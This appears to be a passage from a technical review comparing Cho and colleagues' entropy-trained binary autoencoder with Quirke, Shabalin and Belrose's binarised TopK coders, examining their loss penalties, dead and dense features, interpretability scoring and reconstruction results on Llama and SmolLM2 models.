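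The single-level units are also easier to explain. One could mean "third word of the sentence", whereas the last binary digit would mean "an odd-numbered position", and a person would have to read all the digits to recover the level.

Cho and colleagues build the digit code into a variant of their design called more-bit decoding. It combines each group of units into one number before the decoder, using weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on. The penalty still applies to the separate units, but researchers interpret the combined number. This avoids having to explain single digits, but the feature is no longer purely binary.

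The encoder restricts which of these codes the autoencoder can learn. If the model stores the quantity along a single direction, each unit's score rises or falls steadily with it, so a unit can switch only once between level 0 and level 7. This rules out the binary code, whose middle digit would have to switch on at 2, off at 4 and on again at 6. It also rules out a code with one unit per level, because the unit for level 3 would have to switch on and then off. That leaves only the threshold code, and all seven of its units fire on at least 12.5% of tokens.

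An ordinary SAE needs at most an antipodal pair of dense features for the same quantity. A binary code would have more dense features here, though each would have a simple meaning. The other two codes are possible only if additional directions in the activations also distinguish the levels, which may happen when a model represents a quantity along a curve.

### The covariance penalty may do more than the entropy penalty

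Cho and colleagues justify the small entropy weight by comparing magnitudes. Late in training, the reconstruction error is around 0.001 to 0.01 and the entropy is around 1 to 1,000, so the weighted entropy is at most about 0.0001. They don't make this comparison for the covariance penalty, which has the same weight but is a sum over about 67 million pairs of units.

Even perfectly independent units have non-zero covariances in a batch of 512, by chance. For two units that are each on half the time, the average size of the chance covariance is about

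$$0.8 \times \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{512}} \approx 0.0088.$$

If all 8,192 units were like this, the weighted penalty would be about 0.059, more than a hundred times their weighted entropy and at least six times the reconstruction error. The penalty would be about 0.021 if every unit fired 10% of the time, and about 0.001 if every unit fired 1% of the time.

The loss as printed discourages units that are on about half the time, mostly through the covariance penalty. This pressure is symmetric, since a unit on 99% of the time has the same chance covariances as one on 1% of the time. It also has little to do with whether features duplicate each other. The chance covariances shrink with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch should halve this part of the penalty and allow denser units.

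In their synthetic test, Cho and colleagues compared the full loss with one that had both penalty weights set to zero, so the test does not show which penalty matters. Setting only the entropy weight to zero could separate their effects.

### Reviving units that are off

The best argument that binary codes avoid dead features relies on the surrogate gradient. Unlike a ReLU feature, a binary unit just below its threshold still gets a gradient. If turning it on would reduce the reconstruction error on some token, training raises its score on that token, without resampling or AuxK.

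The effect depends on how far the score is from zero. The surrogate gradient is 0.25 at a score of zero, 0.10 at −2, 0.007 at −5 and 0.00005 at −10. For very negative scores it is nearly equal to $e^{z}$, the function that ghost gradients use, so the limit that Simon and colleagues suspected in ghost gradients should apply here too.

The surrogate gradient also shrinks for large positive scores, so an always-on binary unit with a high score receives almost no gradient. Training can correct an always-on feature in an ordinary SAE because that feature keeps receiving gradient. The binary unit is as hard to correct as a dead feature and carries as little information, but counting the units that never fire would not detect it.

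The entropy penalty acts on units near the threshold through the same surrogate gradient and pushes the rarely firing ones further down. A unit that fires on one token in 10,000 doesn't fire at all in about 95% of batches. Its average in those batches is zero, where the slope of the penalty as printed is infinite, so the implementation must treat zero as a special case or add a small constant. With a small constant, the downward push would be strongest on the silent units that need to start firing again, although the penalty's weight of $10^{-7}$ limits it.

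### An encoder without a bias

The encoder as printed has no bias, and the autoencoder doesn't subtract the average activation from its input. It adds the bias $b$ only after decoding. If the average activation were far from zero, many units would therefore be always off and many others always on at the start of training. Cho and colleagues don't report the average activation of the layers they used, so the size of this problem is unknown.

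Subtracting only the average would create a different problem. Units would often fire on noise, because their thresholds are fixed at zero. Suppose a concept is present on 1% of tokens and adds 1 to a unit's score, while everything else adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After centring, the score on tokens without the concept averages −0.01, so the unit would fire on about 46% of them.

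A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two cases almost perfectly. Without an encoder bias, a unit can get such a threshold only from a part of the input that is constant across tokens, such as the average activation. If the unit's weights along the average activation add −0.5 to every score, they act as a bias. The binary autoencoder therefore depends on an offset that could also make its units constant. Centring the input and giving each unit a trainable bias would solve both problems.

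### Burstiness as a substitute for strength

A binary unit has no activation strength to rank by, so Cho and colleagues use burstiness, which measures how far the unit's value lies from its average $p_i$ over a large sample:

$$\beta_i = \log_2 \lvert h_i - p_i \rvert.$$

A unit that is on 10% of the time has a burstiness of $\log_2 0.9 = -0.15$ when it is on and $\log_2 0.1 = -3.3$ when it is off. Burstiness is never positive, and values closer to zero count as stronger.

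Burstiness is closely related to surprisal, the standard measure of how much information an event carries. If $P$ is the probability of the value that a unit took, surprisal is $-\log_2 P$ and burstiness is $\log_2(1 - P)$. Both rise as $P$ falls, so they rank units in the same order, as Cho and colleagues prove. But burstiness hardly separates rare units from very rare ones. When a unit that fires on 10% of tokens is on, its surprisal is 3.3 bits and its burstiness is −0.15. For a unit that fires on 0.1% of tokens, the values are 10 bits and −0.001.

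A unit that is usually on counts as strong when it is off. For example, in the diagram in the conference version by 趙 and colleagues, a unit with an average of 0.7 is off and gets a magnitude of 0.7 (before the logarithm).

A count of dense features that relies on burstiness can miss units that are on for most tokens. When Cho and colleagues compress activations, they use a burstiness cutoff of $\log_2 0.5$, which stores only the units for which $\lvert h_i - p_i \rvert$ exceeds 0.5. These are the units in their less common state. If only stored units count as active, no unit can count as active on more than half of all tokens, whatever its firing rate. A unit that is on for 95% of tokens counts as active on only 5%, which is below the usual cutoff for dense features.

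A binary unit that is on for 95% of tokens has an inverse that is on for the other 5%, so the choice between them is only a matter of labelling. If a unit is off only at commas, a researcher can learn what it tracks by looking at the tokens where it is off.

The rule that Cho and colleagues use to select features for interpretation is harder to defend as a measure of density. It counts only the ten units with the highest burstiness on each token as active. If 8,192 units each fired on about 1% of tokens, about 82 would fire on an average token, but only the ten rarest would count. A dense unit that fires on 30% of tokens would almost never be among those ten, so it could look inactive. The same rule would hide the dense features of an ordinary SAE whose activations had been converted to zeros and ones.

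In a binary code, the units that correspond to dense features are those that are on for a middling share of tokens, because swapping their "on" and "off" labels can't make them rare. A fair count would use the raw values of $h$ and include every unit that is on for 10% to 90% of tokens.

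## Experiments with the entropy-trained binary autoencoder

Cho and colleagues published their results in September 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026. The revision keeps the main counts and adds a proof about burstiness, an example of steering, and decoding with more bits. The Japanese conference version followed in March 2026 and was not peer reviewed. In the September version, the researchers wrote that they planned to release their code and trained autoencoders once a venue accepted the paper.

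They claim that their autoencoder avoids dense features and extracts more interpretable features than the designs they compared it with. They tested this on layers 5, 9, 11 and 14 of Llama 3.2-1B and layer 20 of Llama 3.2-3B. For the 1B model, they collected about 8.2 million activation vectors by running it on the Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, books, academic papers and computer code, and trained on 80% of them. Every autoencoder had 8,192 units for the 1B model and 12,288 for the 3B model.

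### How the scoring works

Most automatic scoring asks a language model to read and predict activation strengths as numbers, which language models do unreliably. Cho and colleagues replaced this with a procedure called ComSem, short for "common semantics", that uses only words:

1. Take tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of novels, and compute the strength of every feature on each token. For an SAE the strength is the activation, and for the binary autoencoder it is burstiness.
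2. Select the ten strongest features on each token, and file the token and its sentence under each of them.
3. Count a feature as active if it has collected enough tokens.
4. Show five of those tokens, with their sentences, to GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini, two OpenAI models. The model writes a short phrase for what they have in common, such as "body part nouns".
5. Show the model up to eight further tokens from the same feature, and ask whether the phrase describes each one. The share of "yes" answers is the feature's score.

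The test covers only tokens on which the feature was among the ten strongest, so it measures recall but not precision. For example, if a feature responds to kitchen tools and the model describes it as "household objects", the description fits every test token and the score is perfect, even though the feature does not respond to chairs or lamps. The instructions forbid very general phrases such as "words" or "English tokens", which limits the problem but does not remove it.

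A feature counts as interpretable if its score is above zero, so a single "yes" from the judging model is enough. If the model wrongly answered "yes" 10% of the time, a meaningless feature tested on eight tokens would have a 57% chance of passing. The mean score is therefore more informative than the number of interpretable features.

The printed pseudocode also probably contains an error. It tests at most eight tokens but divides by the number of tokens left after the first five. A feature with 1,000 tokens could then score at most 0.008, which would penalize dense features heavily. The published examples have scores such as 0.75 and 0.875, which are multiples of 1/8, so the experiments probably divided by the number of tokens tested.

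The main ComSem comparison has no random-feature baseline, so it does not show how much of a score comes from the procedure itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, 2026) recommends using such baselines routinely, because high average scores do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned.

### The main comparison

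The table gives the number of active features, with the mean GPT-4.1 score in brackets. "Rescaled ReLU" is the ReLU SAE after shifting and scaling each feature's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Model and layer | Units | Binary | TopK | ReLU | Rescaled ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 8,192 | 3,012 (0.439) | 3,531 (0.445) | 1,922 (0.294) | 567 (0.269) |
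| 1B, layer 9 | 8,192 | 4,675 (0.394) | 3,179 (0.461) | 1,914 (0.254) | 3,161 (0.294) |
| 1B, layer 11 | 8,192 | 5,464 (0.382) | 3,417 (0.452) | 2,065 (0.260) | 744 (0.278) |
| 1B, layer 14 | 8,192 | 6,120 (0.323) | 2,702 (0.418) | 2,528 (0.217) | 3,962 (0.274) |
| 3B, layer 20 | 12,288 | 9,308 (0.348) | 3,234 (0.425) | 1,923 (0.312) | 2,122 (0.294) |

The binary autoencoder has the most active features in four of the five rows, but TopK has more at layer 5. TopK also has the higher mean score in every row, with either judging model. Multiplying the number of active features by the mean score gives a rough combined total. By this measure, the binary autoencoder has a substantial advantage in later layers but none at layer 5, the earliest. The totals at layer 5 are about 1,320 for the binary autoencoder and 1,570 for TopK, and at layer 14 they are about 1,980 and 1,130. In the 3B model, the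 binary autoencoder's total is more than twice TopK's.

Cho and colleagues suggest that the growth with depth may occur because later layers hold more continuous attributes, which a binary code has to split into several units. If so, part of the advantage comes from counting the same attribute more times, since an attribute that takes one or two SAE features could count as five or six binary ones.

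### What "active" means here

The caption of the main table requires more than eight tokens for a feature to count as active, while the pseudocode requires at least six. The lower threshold fits the reported results better. The pseudocode's default sample is 8,192 tokens, and each token can count towards ten features, which gives 81,920 counts in all. If each active feature needed nine counts, there could be at most 9,102 active features, but the binary autoencoder for the 3B model has 9,308. A minimum of six would allow up to 13,653.

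If the sample really was that size, it was far too small to identify dead features. A unit that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire less than once, on average, in such a sample. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead only if it did not fire over 10 million tokens, about 1,200 times the size of this sample.

The sample is also entirely fiction, although the autoencoders were trained on the much more varied Pile. A unit that detects programming code or chemical formulas would almost never activate on it. The published examples are even narrower, and the same few characters (Megan, Mason, Noah, Emma) recur throughout them.

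Between 24% and 63% of the binary units were inactive in this test, depending on the layer, compared with 57% to 74% of the TopK features. In both groups, some of the inactive ones may be dead, some may fire rarely, and others may fire often without ranking among the ten strongest. Cho and colleagues therefore show that more binary units than TopK features reach the top ten on ordinary fiction, but not that fewer of them are dead.

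The ranking rule may account for some of the difference. Ranking by burstiness favors rare units, which tends to spread the places in the ranking over more of the dictionary, while ranking by activation strength favors features with large values, however often they fire. Two codes with identical on/off patterns could therefore have different numbers of active features. Ranking the TopK SAE's features by rarity as well would test this.

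### The baselines

As Cho and colleagues describe them, none of the baselines includes a remedy for dead features. The TopK SAE keeps 15 features per token and trains only on reconstruction error, and they don't mention AuxK, resampling or a matched initialisation. This gives the binary design an advantage, since its surrogate gradient also reaches units that are off. Wang and colleagues found that AuxK alone left almost no dead features in a TopK SAE trained on attention outputs, so a comparison without it can't show that binary units prevent dead features better than such remedies do.

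The two designs may also differ in sparsity. Cho and colleagues estimate the entropy of Llama's activations at under 700 bits. If a 500-bit code were spread evenly over 8,192 units, about 58 units would be in their less common state on each token, almost four times the 15 that the TopK SAE can use. A larger $k$ would probably have increased the number of active TopK features, but the comparison uses only one value of $k$.

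The L1 weight of the ReLU SAE is $10^{-7}$. The printed loss averages the reconstruction error over the batch but sums the penalty, so the effective weight per token is 512 times larger, or about $5 \times 10^{-5}$. That may be too weak, depending on the size of the activations and on the resulting L0, which the main table does not include. The formula also allows the SAE to reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors, which Anthropic's 2024 method prevents.

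Another baseline, called "Gated ReLU SAE", is a ReLU SAE that sets every activation below a fixed threshold of 0.5 to zero. Unlike the Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, it has no separate parts for choosing features and estimating their strength. The number of active features ranges from 17 at layer 5 to 1,226 at layer 11 and 4,628 in the 3B model, probably because activations grow as each layer adds to the residual stream, so the same threshold removes nearly all of them in early layers and far fewer in later ones. A JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each feature, would avoid this problem. Even so, this baseline has the highest mean score in four of the five rows.

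The last baseline is a transcoder, which has fewer active features than the binary autoencoder in every row. Cho and colleagues do not treat it as a main competitor because it predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input.

### Does the autoencoder have dense features?

The claim that the binary autoencoder has no dense features relies on plots of how often each feature is active. Cho and colleagues describe the binary units as concentrated at low frequencies, while the SAE has a long tail of frequently active features. Their plots for other layers of the 1B model show the same pattern.

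In the text, they describe the plotted quantity only as "activation frequency" and don't specify whether a binary unit counts as active when its raw value is 1, when its burstiness passes a cutoff, or when its burstiness is among the ten highest. The choice could decide the result, because both burstiness rules can hide units that are on for a large share of tokens.

A second set of plots, which shows the strength of every feature on every input, does use burstiness. The SAE plots have vertical stripes, each representing a feature that is strong on nearly all inputs, and the binary plots have none. But burstiness makes such stripes almost impossible, because a unit that is nearly always on counts as strong only when it is off. Cho and colleagues say that burstiness helps suppress dense activations.

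If the frequency plots use raw values, they are good evidence for the claim, and would also show that training avoids the mostly-on mirror images that the printed entropy formula favours. If they use burstiness, they are weak evidence about density. Cho and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the average value of each unit, which they must already have because burstiness is calculated from it. The question matters more because another study from September 2025 found dense features in a different kind of binary coder.

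### Low scores and hidden features

Cho and colleagues accept that their mean scores are not the highest. They argue that their autoencoder finds additional features that are hard to describe from single tokens, and that these lower the average.

Some of their examples support this. One unit at layer 14 fires on word fragments that end in "em", as in "trembled" and "lemme". GPT-4.1 described it as "tokens related to trembling or shaking actions", and the unit scored zero. The unit follows a clear pattern, but language models often miss patterns in spelling. Other zero-scoring units fire on function words such as "only" and "as" in similar contexts, or on fragments with no obvious connection.

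The researchers also used UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together, to map the activations for three high-scoring and three low-scoring features in two dimensions. The high-scoring features' activations formed clear clusters, while the low-scoring features' were scattered. They conclude that the low-scoring features are more deeply hidden and need a stronger method to extract. But the activations of a unit that fired on noise would also be scattered, and six features is a small sample given that about 2,150 active units at layer 14 scored zero.

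Steering the model with these features could help separate the two cases. A single example, like the one in the February version, can show that one direction influences the model. Supporting the argument about hidden features would require testing many low-scoring units, with random directions as a control.

Cho and colleagues also compare mean scores after removing the lowest-scoring features only from the binary autoencoder. It then has the highest mean, but removing the lowest-scoring features always raises the mean. A similar adjustment for TopK can be calculated from the main table. Removing TopK's zero-scoring features leaves its total score unchanged, so the new mean is the old mean multiplied by the number of active features and divided by the number that score above zero.

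| Model and layer | Binary features kept | Mean score | TopK features above zero | Mean score (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 11 | 3,500 | 0.574 | 2,684 | 0.575 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 3,970 | 0.496 | 2,004 | 0.564 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 5,700 | 0.544 | 2,508 | 0.548 |

The binary autoencoder no longer leads in mean score, but in two of the three rows it still has more features at about the same mean score. This is a better argument for it than the published comparison. The published row for the 3B model also mistakenly lists 6,805 interpretable features among the 5,700 kept; 6,805 is the count from before the selection.

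Cho and colleagues also use the covariance between decoder vectors to measure how diverse the features are. Low covariance means that few decoder vectors point in similar directions, so the measure is useful for detecting duplicate features. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an untrained decoder would do well on this measure too. Dead features could improve the result if they kept their random starting directions. Covariance also grows with the length of the vectors, so a fair comparison between designs requires scaling their decoder vectors to the same length.

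### Is rescaling what helps?

Cho and colleagues attribute much of the dense and dead feature problem to differences in scale between SAE features. If they are right, rescaling an ordinary SAE should help even without binary units. They tested this with the rescaled ReLU SAE and report higher interpretability scores.

Rescaling had mixed results. It raised the number of active features at layers 9 and 14, and slightly in the 3B model, but cut it from 1,922 to 567 at layer 5 and from 2,065 to 744 at layer 11. The mean GPT-4.1 score rose in three rows and fell in two. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, it rose in four. Cho and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to SAE training not accounting for sparsity across tokens and to SAE activations having distributions that are hard to estimate.

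The small sample could also explain the falls. When a rarely active feature fires, its rescaled activation is very large. For example, a feature that is on for one token in 10,000, always with the same activation, fires at about 100 standard deviations above its mean. Such features displace more common ones from the top ten, but each fires too rarely to reach six tokens. In a sample of a million tokens, many of them might count as active.

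The experiment changes only how the features are ranked. The SAE and its firing rates stay the same, so the experiment can't show whether training with binary units reduces density. Cho and colleagues also didn't rescale the TopK SAE, which was the stronger baseline by mean score in every row.

### How well the entropy estimate works

On synthetic data, the estimated entropy closely matched the true entropy regardless of the number of hidden units. But such data are easy for a binary code to represent, because each direction is either fully present or fully absent, independently of the others. The entropy penalty was also five times its default strength, and the covariance penalty was ten times its default. The test shows that the method can work on data that fit its assumptions, but it is weaker evidence about real activations, which include continuous and correlated quantities.

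Without the two penalties, the estimates were higher but still fairly close to the true values. On data with two directions, the entropy stayed high at first, then fell sharply even though nothing in the loss rewarded this, and finally oscillated. With the penalties, it fell smoothly. Training for reconstruction alone therefore pushes this autoencoder towards short codes, at least on simple data.

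Cho and colleagues then measured entropy in Llama 3.2-1B, training a separate autoencoder for each layer and token position. Entropy rose as more text came before the token, then levelled off. Deeper layers levelled off later and at higher values, which the researchers interpret as a limit on how much information each layer can carry. They also gave the model up to eight solved examples before asking it to classify a film review as positive or negative. More examples lowered the entropy at the last token, so they suggest that the model learns from examples by discarding irrelevant information. These comparisons are reliable only when the reconstruction errors are similar, because an autoencoder that reconstructs less of the activation needs fewer bits.

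### What compression reveals about reconstruction

Cho and colleagues compress activations by storing only the indices of the units in their less common state. To decompress a vector, they start with every unit in its more common state, switch the stored units, and run the decoder. The original activations were 16,713 MB. The table shows the compressed size and the average cosine similarity between original and reconstructed vectors, for the default penalty weights and for weights a hundred times smaller.

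| Layer | Size, default weights | Cosine similarity | Size, weights ÷ 100 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 141 MB | 0.681 | 170 MB | 0.748 |
| 9 | 173 MB | 0.760 | 183 MB | 0.809 |
| 11 | 166 MB | 0.800 | 206 MB | 0.831 |
| 14 | 178 MB | 0.816 | 270 MB | 0.860 |

The compressed data take up roughly 1% of the original space. Switching the units at the stored indices restores the binary code exactly, so all of the error comes from the autoencoder. The default columns therefore show how well it reconstructs activations on BookCorpus.

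The autoencoder reconstructs activations rather poorly. A cosine similarity of 0.681 corresponds to an angle of 47 degrees. Even with the best possible rescaling, a reconstruction at that angle would leave about 54% of the vector's squared length unexplained. Part of the similarity may also come from the decoder bias, which can reproduce the average activation without any features. Cho and colleagues attribute the low values to a training loss that ignores "radial information", but rescaling a vector doesn't change its cosine similarity, so the low values mean that the directions are wrong.

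The paper lists the remaining reconstruction error as a limitation. This error also affects the main comparison, which in the September version doesn't report reconstruction error for any design. Features that describe only part of the activations could leave out some of the dense signals that Sun and colleagues found.

The table is also the only evidence of how the penalties affect real activations. Weakening them a hundredfold increased the compressed size by 6% to 52% and improved the cosine similarity at every layer. The column heading suggests that these sizes include the autoencoder's own weights, which take up 134 MB at 32 bits each. If so, the codes themselves grew by a larger percentage. Both penalties changed together, so the result does not separate the effect of the entropy penalty from that of the covariance penalty. It also does not include firing rates for individual units.

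### More-bit decoding

More-bit decoding, which combines groups of binary units into numbers before the decoder, improves reconstruction. At layer 11, it reduced the error by 40%, from 0.0110 to 0.0066. It also reduced the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841.

Part of that fall may come from the grouping alone. If the autoencoder still had 8,192 binary units, groups of two would give 4,096 combined features, and the 2,841 active ones would be 69% of them, compared with 67% in the ordinary binary version. Groups of three would give only 2,730 features, fewer than the number reported active.

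Under that assumption, each feature is about as likely to be active as before, but the dictionary has half as many features. The combined features can take four values instead of two, so the improvement in reconstruction suggests that some of the information the binary units missed was how strongly a feature was present. The result also reduces the binary design's apparent lead over TopK in the number of active features. At layer 11, the TopK SAE had 3,417 active features, more than the version of the binary autoencoder with the better reconstruction.

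## Experiments with binarised TopK coders, and why the two studies disagree

In September 2025, Cho and colleagues reported that their binary autoencoder avoids dense features. The same month, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, found that binary coders have more dense features than ordinary ones. Unlike Cho and colleagues, they wanted to get rid of weak activations.

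### The trouble with weak activations

Many features have a clear meaning only when they fire strongly. Quirke and colleagues describe one such feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model from Hugging Face. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature fires inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code. At lower strengths it also fires in many contexts unrelated to code, which a researcher who read only the strongest examples would miss.

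A binary feature cannot fire weakly, so when it fires wrongly it adds more error than an ordinary feature firing weakly would. Suppose a feature's decoder vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the remaining error. An ordinary feature that wrongly fires at strength 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared error, while a binary feature adds 1. Training should therefore lead a binary feature to fire only where its full vector is useful.

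### How the coders work

The encoder computes a raw score $z_i$ for each feature, as in an ordinary TopK SAE. It then sets the selected features to one:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The decoder sums the vectors of the $k$ selected features without scaling them. Training uses the derivative of a sigmoid as a surrogate gradient.

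A variant called Gumbel GroupMax selects features by dividing the dictionary into $k$ groups and turning on the highest-scoring feature in each. The Gumbel part, a common technique for training networks that make discrete choices, adds random noise to the scores and computes gradients through a smooth approximation of the choice. This can give some gradient to features that aren't selected.

Quirke and colleagues trained binary and continuous (real-valued) coders on two sizes of SmolLM2, with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For the small model, they trained SAEs and transcoders on the MLPs of layers 0, 9, 18 and 27, with $k$ from 16 to 128 and three random seeds. For the large model, they report a single run of transcoders at four layers, with $k = 32$.

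The transcoders have a skip connection, a direct linear path from input to output that bypasses the features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) proposed this design and found that transcoder features are significantly more interpretable than SAE features from the same model and data.

### More dense features, not fewer

Quirke and colleagues compared how often binary and continuous features fired over 10 million tokens, using skip-transcoders on layer 9 of the small model. The most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. The very frequent binary features tended to have low interpretability scores, and the published examples for one of them show no recognisable pattern.

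These are raw firing rates, so the result doesn't depend on a substitute for activation strength, but it comes from one layer of one small model. The skip connection may also help explain why the continuous coder has no dense features, since a signal that affects the MLP's output linearly can pass through the skip connection instead. The binary coder has the same connection, so this can't by itself explain why the two differ.

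### What the frequent features may carry

Quirke and colleagues suggest that information once held in weak activations moves into frequent features. This could happen because binary features cannot fire weakly. When a continuous feature fires at a fifth of its usual strength, it adds a small correction to the reconstruction. Its binary version has to add five times as much or nothing, so it usually stays off, and the correction remains in the error. Many features leave such remainders on many tokens. If the remainders share a direction, one additional feature whose vector points that way could reduce much of this error. It would fire often, on tokens that have little else in common.

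An experiment by Cho and colleagues fits the idea that information about strength moves into other features. They used more-bit decoding, which lets each feature take more than two values, and going from one bit per feature to four nearly halved the number of active features. The dictionary had 8,192 combined features at every setting, so the drop didn't simply come from grouping the units into a smaller dictionary. A code that can record strength seems to need fewer active features, but the experiment doesn't show that the additional features in the one-bit version are dense.

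The fixed $k$ could also explain the dense features. Suppose that $k = 32$ but a token needs only 20 features at full strength. An ordinary TopK coder can set the other 12 activations close to zero, but a binary coder has to add 12 more vectors at full length. It would add the least error by keeping some features with very short vectors, or with vectors that the decoder bias can cancel, and turning them on whenever a token needs fewer than 32 features. If the average token needed 12 of these filler features, 24 of them would be enough, each firing on half of all tokens. The selection rule would make them dense regardless of what happened to weak activations.

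Some frequent features might also be threshold units, which a binary encoder needs to represent a quantity such as position in the text. These units should have simple meanings, though, and the tests that Sun and colleagues used for position could identify them.

Quirke and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on these explanations. They sorted the features of a binary transcoder at layer 9 by interpretability score and divided them into groups with roughly equal numbers of firings. They then switched off one group at a time and measured how much worse the language model predicted text. The damage was about the same for nearly every group, but greater for two groups of very interpretable features.

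The low-scoring groups should contain most of the very frequent features, so those features seem to contribute about as much per firing as moderately interpretable ones. This is evidence against fillers with very short vectors. It doesn't rule out fillers that the bias cancels, because switching those off leaves the bias uncorrected, which damages the output. Replacing each feature with its average value, instead of zero, would avoid this problem. A more direct test of whether the fixed $k$ causes dense features would be to let the number of active binary features vary from token to token and check whether the dense ones disappear.

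### Interpretability depends on the average

Quirke and colleagues used two automatic tests, each scored by F1. In detection, a language model judges whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether one highlighted token activates the feature.

On the small model, binary features had a better unweighted average score. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each score by firing rate, continuous coders did slightly better, because the low scores of the dense binary features cancelled the gain.

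Detection is poorly suited to dense features because it needs passages where the feature never fires, and there are almost none. If a feature fires independently on half of all tokens, only about one in four billion 32-token passages will contain no firing. At a firing rate of 10%, the share is still only about 3%. Fuzzing tests single tokens, so it should work better for these features.

High scores can also be misleading. One binary feature with perfect scores on both tests fires on "search", "looking" and "quest", but stays off at several other occurrences of the same words. The tests draw their negative examples at random, so they seldom include cases where one of these words appears but the feature is off.

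The run on the larger model does not fit the main result:

| SmolLM2-1.7B, F1 score | Binary | Continuous | Binary lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 | 0.101 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by firing rate | 0.801 | 0.658 | 0.143 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 | 0.169 |
| Detection, weighted by firing rate | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.032 |

Binary features score better than continuous ones on every measure, and their lead in fuzzing grows when the scores are weighted. That lead should have shrunk if dense features always cancelled the benefit of binary activations. The two detection scores for the continuous coders are identical to three digits, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

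This run used one seed and one value of $k$, so it can't overturn the result for the small model. The problem may still shrink in larger models or dictionaries. These transcoders had an expansion factor of 64, which would be about 131,000 features for a model with 2,048 dimensions. Comparing raw firing rates in the two models would show whether the larger one has fewer dense binary features or has dense features that are easier to explain.

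### Reconstruction and sparse probing

Binary coders left more of the variation in the activations unexplained, and they damaged the language model's predictions more when Quirke and colleagues replaced the original activations with the coders' output. Some loss is unavoidable if a feature's strength carries information. For example, if a feature's strength on the tokens where it fires is spread evenly between 0 and 2, replacing every value with 1 leaves a quarter of its squared activation unexplained. Binary coders can recover this only by using more features.

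The two studies agree on reconstruction more than their summaries suggest. In the revised paper by Cho and colleagues, the binary autoencoder's error is higher than the TopK SAE's in all five comparisons, by between 25% and 100%, based on values given to one significant digit. Cho and colleagues nonetheless see no significant difference in reconstruction between their design and the others.

The results are more favourable to binary features on sparse probing, which measures how well a simple classifier can identify a labelled property of text from only a few features. The table shows the results for skip-transcoders on the small model, averaged over three seeds. Finetuning is a further round of training after the main one.

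| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Gumbel binary | Continuous, finetuned | Binary, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In Quirke and colleagues' results, binary coders scored higher than continuous ones at three of the four layers and lower at layer 0, both before and after finetuning. These results don't support their statement that binary coders did worse before finetuning and better afterwards. Among the coders without finetuning, the Gumbel variant scored highest at every layer, though its lead at layer 0 was far smaller than the variation between seeds.

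This result is compatible with the poor scores of the dense features. A probe uses only the few features that best predict a label, so a coder can have many uninterpretable dense features and still do well on probing.

### Binary units can die too

When Quirke and colleagues trained binary SAEs with Adam, nearly all the features died, so they switched optimisers. Binary activations alone therefore don't prevent dead features.

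As in an ordinary TopK SAE, such a collapse also makes the surviving features dense.

TopK selection probably contributed to the collapse, since a feature outside the top $k$ gets no gradient. Adam's out-of-date gradient averages may have made this worse, as Wang and colleagues describe for ordinary SAEs. Cho and colleagues also used Adam and report no such collapse. A plausible reason is that every unit in their design gets some gradient, even when it is off.

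Quirke and colleagues plotted the share of dead features during training at each value of $k$. They report that some coders with $k = 16$ still had many dead features after the change of optimiser, and warn that resolving this might change their results. The warning covers sparse coders in general, so it doesn't support the claim that binary codes avoid dead features. It also isn't evidence that binary codes have more of them than continuous codes with the new optimiser.

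### The case for mixing binary and continuous features

Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary coders for most purposes. They removed weak activations, one source of uninterpretable activity, but the uninterpretable activity seemed to return as frequent features. They suspect that some polysemanticity cannot be eliminated, which would make it misguided to try to decompose a model fully into interpretable features, but they say they cannot prove this.

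The experiments by Quirke and colleagues only weakly support so general a conclusion. If the frequent features fill slots left over by a fixed $k$, a different selection rule might remove them. The dictionaries may also have been too small. Quirke and colleagues themselves suggest that binary coders could need a larger dictionary than anyone can train at reasonable cost.

They propose that future designs mix binary and continuous features, because some concepts are matters of degree and others are not. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) offers some evidence for this from a different kind of experiment, on language models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which makes their circuits easier to trace. The researchers gradually replaced real-valued activations in a circuit with a step function that has two values, the average activation above a threshold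 and the average below it. They tried thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between the lowest and highest activation.

Two values were often enough for the model to do its task, although the results were very noisy. Some units that needed more than two values were still easy to understand. One unit in a bracket-counting task took three values, for text outside any list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Other units had values that grew steadily through the text, which let the model pay more attention to recent tokens. A binary coder would have to split each of these signals between several features. But these units come from specially trained models, so the share that needs more than two values may be different in ordinary models.

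### Comparing the two studies

The two studies made different comparisons, so their claims don't directly contradict each other. Quirke and colleagues compared binary with continuous activations under the same selection rule. Cho and colleagues compared a complete design, with binary units and batch penalties, against several ordinary SAEs. Both claims could be right if binary activations encourage dense features and the batch penalties prevent them.

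| | Entropy-trained binary autoencoder | Binarised TopK coder |
|---|---|---|
| What limits activity | entropy and covariance penalties over a batch | exactly $k$ features on per token |
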